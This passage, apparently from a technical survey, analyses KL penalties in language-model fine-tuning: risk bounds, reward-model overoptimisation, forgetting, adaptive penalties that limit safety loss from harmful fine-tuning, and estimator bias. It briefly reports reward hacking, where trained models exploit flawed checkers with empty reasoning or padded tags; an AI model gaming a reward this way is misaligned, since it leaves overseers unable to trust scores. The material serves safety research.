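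Policy 1's worst-case risk is 20%, lower than the reference model's 30%, so a developer who compares only these two figures would miss the harm to group B. To bound the gap using worst-case risk, the developer also needs the reference model's lowest risk within the set, which is 5% here. The bound is then 20 − 5 = 15 points, about twice the true worst-case gap.

Developers can get a tighter bound by applying the KL dual directly to the difference between the models. If g(x) is the risk gap on prompt x, the largest average gap over prompt distributions within ρ nats of D is

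min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ·log E_D[exp(g(x)/λ)] }.

A budget of 0.1 nats allows group B's share to rise from 50% to about 72%. Policy 1's average gap then rises from −1.5 points to +2.2, while policy 2's stays below −1. Estimating g(x) requires several responses per prompt from each model. With only one response from each, the formula also treats random variation between responses as a difference between prompts, which makes the bound higher than necessary.

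## KL regularisation in real fine-tuning

Language models write a response one token at a time, and the log ratio of the whole response is the sum of the log ratios at its tokens. Writing y_<t for the text before token t and averaging over responses from π gives the chain rule

KL per response = E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|x,y_<t)‖π_ref(·|x,y_<t)) ].

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. Pinsker's inequality then limits the risk gap only to 2.2, which is uninformative because the loss lies between 0 and 1. To bring that limit down to 0.1, a developer would have to hold the KL divergence to 0.02 nats per response, or 0.00002 nats per token.

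The per-token average also doesn't show where in the response the policy differs from the reference model. Suppose a policy always begins its answer to a dangerous request with a compliant word that the reference model uses 1% of the time, and then copies the reference model. Its KL is 4.6 nats at the first token, but the average over a 1,000-token response is 0.0046 nats per token.

Reported distances are mostly too large for the KL bounds to be useful. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the policies were 27 to 39 nats from the reference model when they scored highest. These distances must be for whole responses, since no plausible policy moves that far at every token. At 27 nats, a policy could respond every time with something the reference model produces once in 500 billion samples. The Mixtral teachers described earlier had a KL of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation,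 or about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

Penalty strengths are harder to compare than distances because β is measured in reward per nat. If a trainer subtracts 0.1 times the average KL per token from a reward for the whole response, each nat of response KL lowers the reward by only 0.0001 when the response has 1,000 tokens. GRPO complicates this further by dividing rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to each prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 if the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 if it succeeds 1% of the time. The same β is therefore about five times weaker on the harder prompt, relative to the original reward.

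### Overoptimisation and early stopping

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

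The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, measured per response, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) depend on the proxy and the method. Best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Reinforcement learning returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. With larger proxies, b was smaller, so the decline began later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

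The formula for reinforcement learning must fail close to the reference model, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, whereas the sub-Gaussian bound limits the gain to a fixed multiple of d. Gao and colleagues also doubt the formula there. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods like DPO when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in KL. True quality can therefore fall with distance even if developers train no separate reward model.

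Most of the 2022 reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, so all the extra proxy reward was error. They concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping, though they had some evidence that this result was sensitive to training settings.

An idealised trainer shows why the two can be equivalent. Suppose each step, without a penalty, multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η·r̂) and renormalises. After k steps the policy is proportional to

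π_ref(y|x)·exp(kη·r̂(x,y)),

which is the RLHF optimum for β = 1/(kη). Stopping earlier then gives the same policy as penalising more. PPO only approximates this trainer, but it does restrain each update relative to a recent version of the policy. The bounds on the risk gap don't distinguish between the two approaches either, since they depend only on the distance reached.

Neither approach makes KL comparable across training methods. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

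Later experiments seldom compare a KL penalty with early stopping at equal KL. In the χPO experiments, DPO's win rate fell with each further round of training at the same β, which shows that a penalty doesn't remove the need for early stopping.

### Training on checkable rewards

Several recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system of this kind, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. This shows that a penalty would hinder training, but not that the movement is safe. A better argument for leaving it out is that the system's reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise, so there is no learned reward model that could fail on unfamiliar responses.

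In theory, a checkable reward also changes the penalty's effect. Suppose the reward is 1 if a response passes the check and 0 otherwise, and the reference model passes with probability p on a given prompt. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05, so the optimal policy almost always passes unless p is extremely small. Its KL from the reference model is at most log(1/p), or 1.6 nats if p is 20%. Moving further from the reference model on that prompt would add almost nothing to the reward.

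As β goes to zero, the optimum becomes the reference model restricted to responses that pass the check. Its density ratio to the reference model is at most 1/p, where p is the reference model's probability of passing on a given prompt. If p is 20%, a harm that the check doesn't cover can become at most five times as common on that prompt.

Without any penalty, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's responses pass only because they exploit a flaw in the check. The restricted reference model uses the exploit 0.5% of the time. A policy that uses it every time earns the same reward at a KL of 6.9 nats, so the two score equally under an objective with no penalty. Even a tiny penalty gives the restricted reference model the higher score, although the training algorithm still has to find it.

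Such flaws do occur. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that some responses satisfied the required format but left the reasoning part empty. When the developers added a reward for length, some new responses just added more empty tags.

The same work found that training without a KL penalty easily collapsed, while β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With so small a coefficient, even a KL divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 from the reward, so the penalty is unlikely to have prevented collapse by discouraging large divergences. It may have helped on prompts where every sampled response earned the same reward, because GRPO then gets no signal from the reward and only the penalty influences the update.

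The penalty was less necessary in other experiments. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training on school mathematics still worked well at β = 0, while β = 0.1 reduced performance more. The method starts the model from partly completed solutions, which makes rewards easier to find and may explain why training stayed stable.

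*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty for models that reason about images. Without it, the model learned faster and scored higher at most steps on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, but its score later declined. The penalised model kept improving and did consistently better on general benchmarks. Stopping early could avoid the late decline, but the model would still lose some general ability, so early stopping is not equivalent to the penalty for abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

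The starting model also matters. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the KL penalty for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning. The penalty was used to counter entropy collapse, in which a policy narrows to a few kinds of response and stops exploring. It was a stronger and more stable remedy than the other measures the developers tried.

### Distance and forgetting

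Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested each version on unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward for success and no KL penalty. As performance on the new task rose, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost much more.

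The KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting, whichever method was used. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), was the best predictor. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL, 80% for total variation distance, and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the network's weights had moved. For the language models, a quadratic curve in KL explained 71%.

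Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether distance from the original model affected forgetting. In the image experiment, many labellings counted as correct, and they calculated the one closest in KL to the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence, at least in that small experiment, that supervised training otherwise causes more forgetting because of the labels it uses.

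They also prove that, for a reward of 0 or 1 and under suitable conditions, policy gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the reference model in reverse KL. If any policy is allowed, this is again the reference model restricted to responses that pass. Training on a model's own responses can therefore favour nearby solutions even without a KL penalty. The theorem doesn't directly explain why forward KL was the best predictor, because forward KL is infinite for a policy that never gives a wrong answer if the reference model sometimes does.

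The KL bounds don't explain the result either, because they limit changes only on the prompts where developers measure the KL, and forgetting happens on other prompts. The link between KL and forgetting is an empirical finding about how networks generalise, and it could fail for a different model or task.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks and measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks. The table gives gains on the target task and losses elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

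| Model | Target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
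| Qwen, 7 billion | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO produced a similar balance of gains and losses with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models also forgot much less under supervised training when they generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the small losses to training on the model's own recent data rather than to the penalty. They report that the relation between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

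Distance from the reference model may still matter despite these results. If training on a model's own responses already keeps it close to the reference model, an additional penalty can prevent little further drift. The decline in *APO* suggests that this protection may not last through longer training.

### Safety loss and adaptive penalties

Supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals quickly. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, tried to prevent this with a KL penalty whose weight depends on the data. Their loss for each batch is

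(1 − β)·(supervised loss) + β·KL,

and a risk score moves β between 0.1 and 0.9. One version gets the score from a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers, and the other asks a second language model to judge the responses. Here β is a weight between two averages over tokens, so its values aren't comparable with those in RLHF.

Their main formula has KL(π‖π_ref), but the implementation they describe computes KL(π_ref‖π) on the training text. In that direction, the two parts of the loss combine into a single cross-entropy, and the best distribution for each next token is a mixture:

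(1 − β)·(the recorded token) + β·π_ref.

If the recorded answer starts with a harmful word that the reference model would almost never use, the best policy gives that word a probability of about 10% at β = 0.9 and 90% at β = 0.1. Goel and colleagues tested fixed weights on 300 harmful examples. Two models complied with 9.3% and 6.7% of harmful requests at β = 0.9, and with more than 89% at β = 0.1. The close agreement may be partly luck, since compliance also depends on later tokens and on how the tester samples responses. But the formula fits the earlier finding that forward KL is weak against new harms.

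With the adaptive weight, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters complied with 2% to 9% of harmful requests after training on the harmful examples. Without a penalty, they complied with more than 96%. For the two models in the fixed-weight test, the compliance rates with the adaptive weight were 9.1% and 6.7%, almost the same as with β fixed at 0.9. The similarity makes sense because a good risk score would be high for every batch of harmful data.

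An adaptive weight should help more when harmful examples are mixed with ordinary ones. Goel and colleagues tested mixtures with 1% to 9% harmful data. They also tested constrained fine-tuning, an earlier method that restricts changes most strongly at the first few tokens. The table gives averages over the five models and five mixtures.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
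|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 83.2% | 71.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 7.4% | 68.2% |
| Adaptive KL weight | 3.9% | 69.3% |

The adaptive method lowered the win rate by about two percentage points and prevented nearly all the safety loss. The comparison doesn't include a fixed KL weight, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from adapting the weight.

Narrow fine-tuning can also weaken safety when the data look harmless. Training on school mathematics problems raised the five models' average compliance with harmful requests from 3.9% to 16.1% without a penalty, and to 9.5% with the adaptive penalty. A score for harmful content will usually be low on mathematics problems, so the adaptive penalty is weakest there. Similarly, when Goel and colleagues trained models to describe themselves as absolutely obedient, one Qwen model's compliance rose from 3.4% to 22.8% without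 a penalty, and to 16.0% with the adaptive penalty.

The mathematics experiment is a poor guide to how much task performance is lost by protecting safety, because fine-tuning made the models worse at mathematics. Average accuracy on test problems fell from 78.5% to 68.6% without a penalty and to 72.2% with the adaptive penalty. Models trained with the penalty were safer and more accurate than those trained without it, but the original models were better on both measures.

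### Estimating the penalty

During reinforcement learning, trainers estimate the KL by averaging log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that the variance of a response's log ratio grows with its length and can overwhelm the learning signal in long chains of reasoning. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each contributing independently to the log ratio with a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02. The log ratio then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.5. At β = 0.1, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a reward that is either 0 or 1.

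Many trainers use a different estimate, which *Scaling Up RL* writes as

u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π.

This is never negative, and its average is the correct KL because u averages to 1 under π. But a correct average doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Suppose the trainer treats the estimate as a loss and differentiates it at the sampled responses. Since the gradient of u is −u·∇log π, the average gradient is

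E_π[(1 − u)·∇log π] = −E_ref[∇log π].

The first part vanishes because ∇log π averages to zero under π. The remaining part is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), so the trainer penalises forward KL even though it measures reverse KL.

In the running example, this mistake is serious. With the reversed reward and β = 0.463, the intended penalty gives a policy with 8.05% harm. Under the forward penalty, training settles where

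0.463·(0.99/(1 − q) − 0.01/q) = 1,

with q the probability of harm. The solution is about 54.5%.

Differentiating the plain log ratio as a loss is even worse, because its average gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect. Trainers can avoid both errors by subtracting β·log(π/π_ref) from each response's reward and training on the result as an ordinary reward.

Tang and colleagues cite two analyses of these problems. Shah and colleagues (2025) found that several common KL estimators produce biased gradients, which can affect training stability. Liu and colleagues (2025) identified a further bias when trainers reuse responses from an older version of the policy without reweighting them. A developer applying the bounds should therefore measure KL(π‖π_ref) separately on fresh responses, whatever estimate the training loss contains.

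### Resetting the reference model

In long training runs, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and slow further learning. *Scaling Up RL* deals with this by resetting the reference model to a more recent version of the policy. The measured KL then restarts from zero, although the policy is as far from the original model as before.

Suppose each stage trains to the RLHF optimum, with the same reward and the same β, and then resets the reference model. Every stage multiplies probabilities by exp(r̂/β), so after k stages the policy is proportional to

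π_ref(y|x)·exp(k·r̂(x,y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the policy that a single stage would reach with the penalty reduced to β/k. The table shows the running example with the reversed reward and β = 0.9.

| Stage | Probability of harm | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 0.036 | 0.110 |
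| 3 | 22.1% | 0.085 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 46.2% | 0.142 | 1.44 |

The four KL values the developer sees add up to 0.28 nats, about a fifth of the true distance. For a Gaussian reward, √KL adds up across stages instead of KL, so eight stages of 0.5 nats each put the policy 32 nats from the original model, rather than the 4 nats given by summing the KL values.

The KL of each stage doesn't bound the total KL, but the earlier argument from total variation extends to any number of stages. For costs between 0 and 1,

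total risk gap ≤ √(KL₁/2) + √(KL₂/2) + … + √(KL_k/2).

For the four stages in the table, this sum allows a gap of 0.69, and the actual gap is 0.45. If every stage has a budget of 0.02 nats, each adds 0.1 to the limit, so after ten stages the limit reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. A developer can avoid relying on the sum by keeping the original reference model and measuring the distance from it directly.

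Several rounds of training can still be worthwhile if each has new information about the reward. Gao and colleagues considered k rounds with a newly trained reward model in each. They assumed that √KL adds up across rounds and that the constants a and b stay the same. Dividing a total distance d equally among the rounds then raises the final gold score by

b·d·log k.

They expect this to fail if the rounds become too short. The gain comes from fresh labels. Resetting the reference model while keeping the same flawed reward doesn't produce it, and in the idealised case only weakens the KL penalty.
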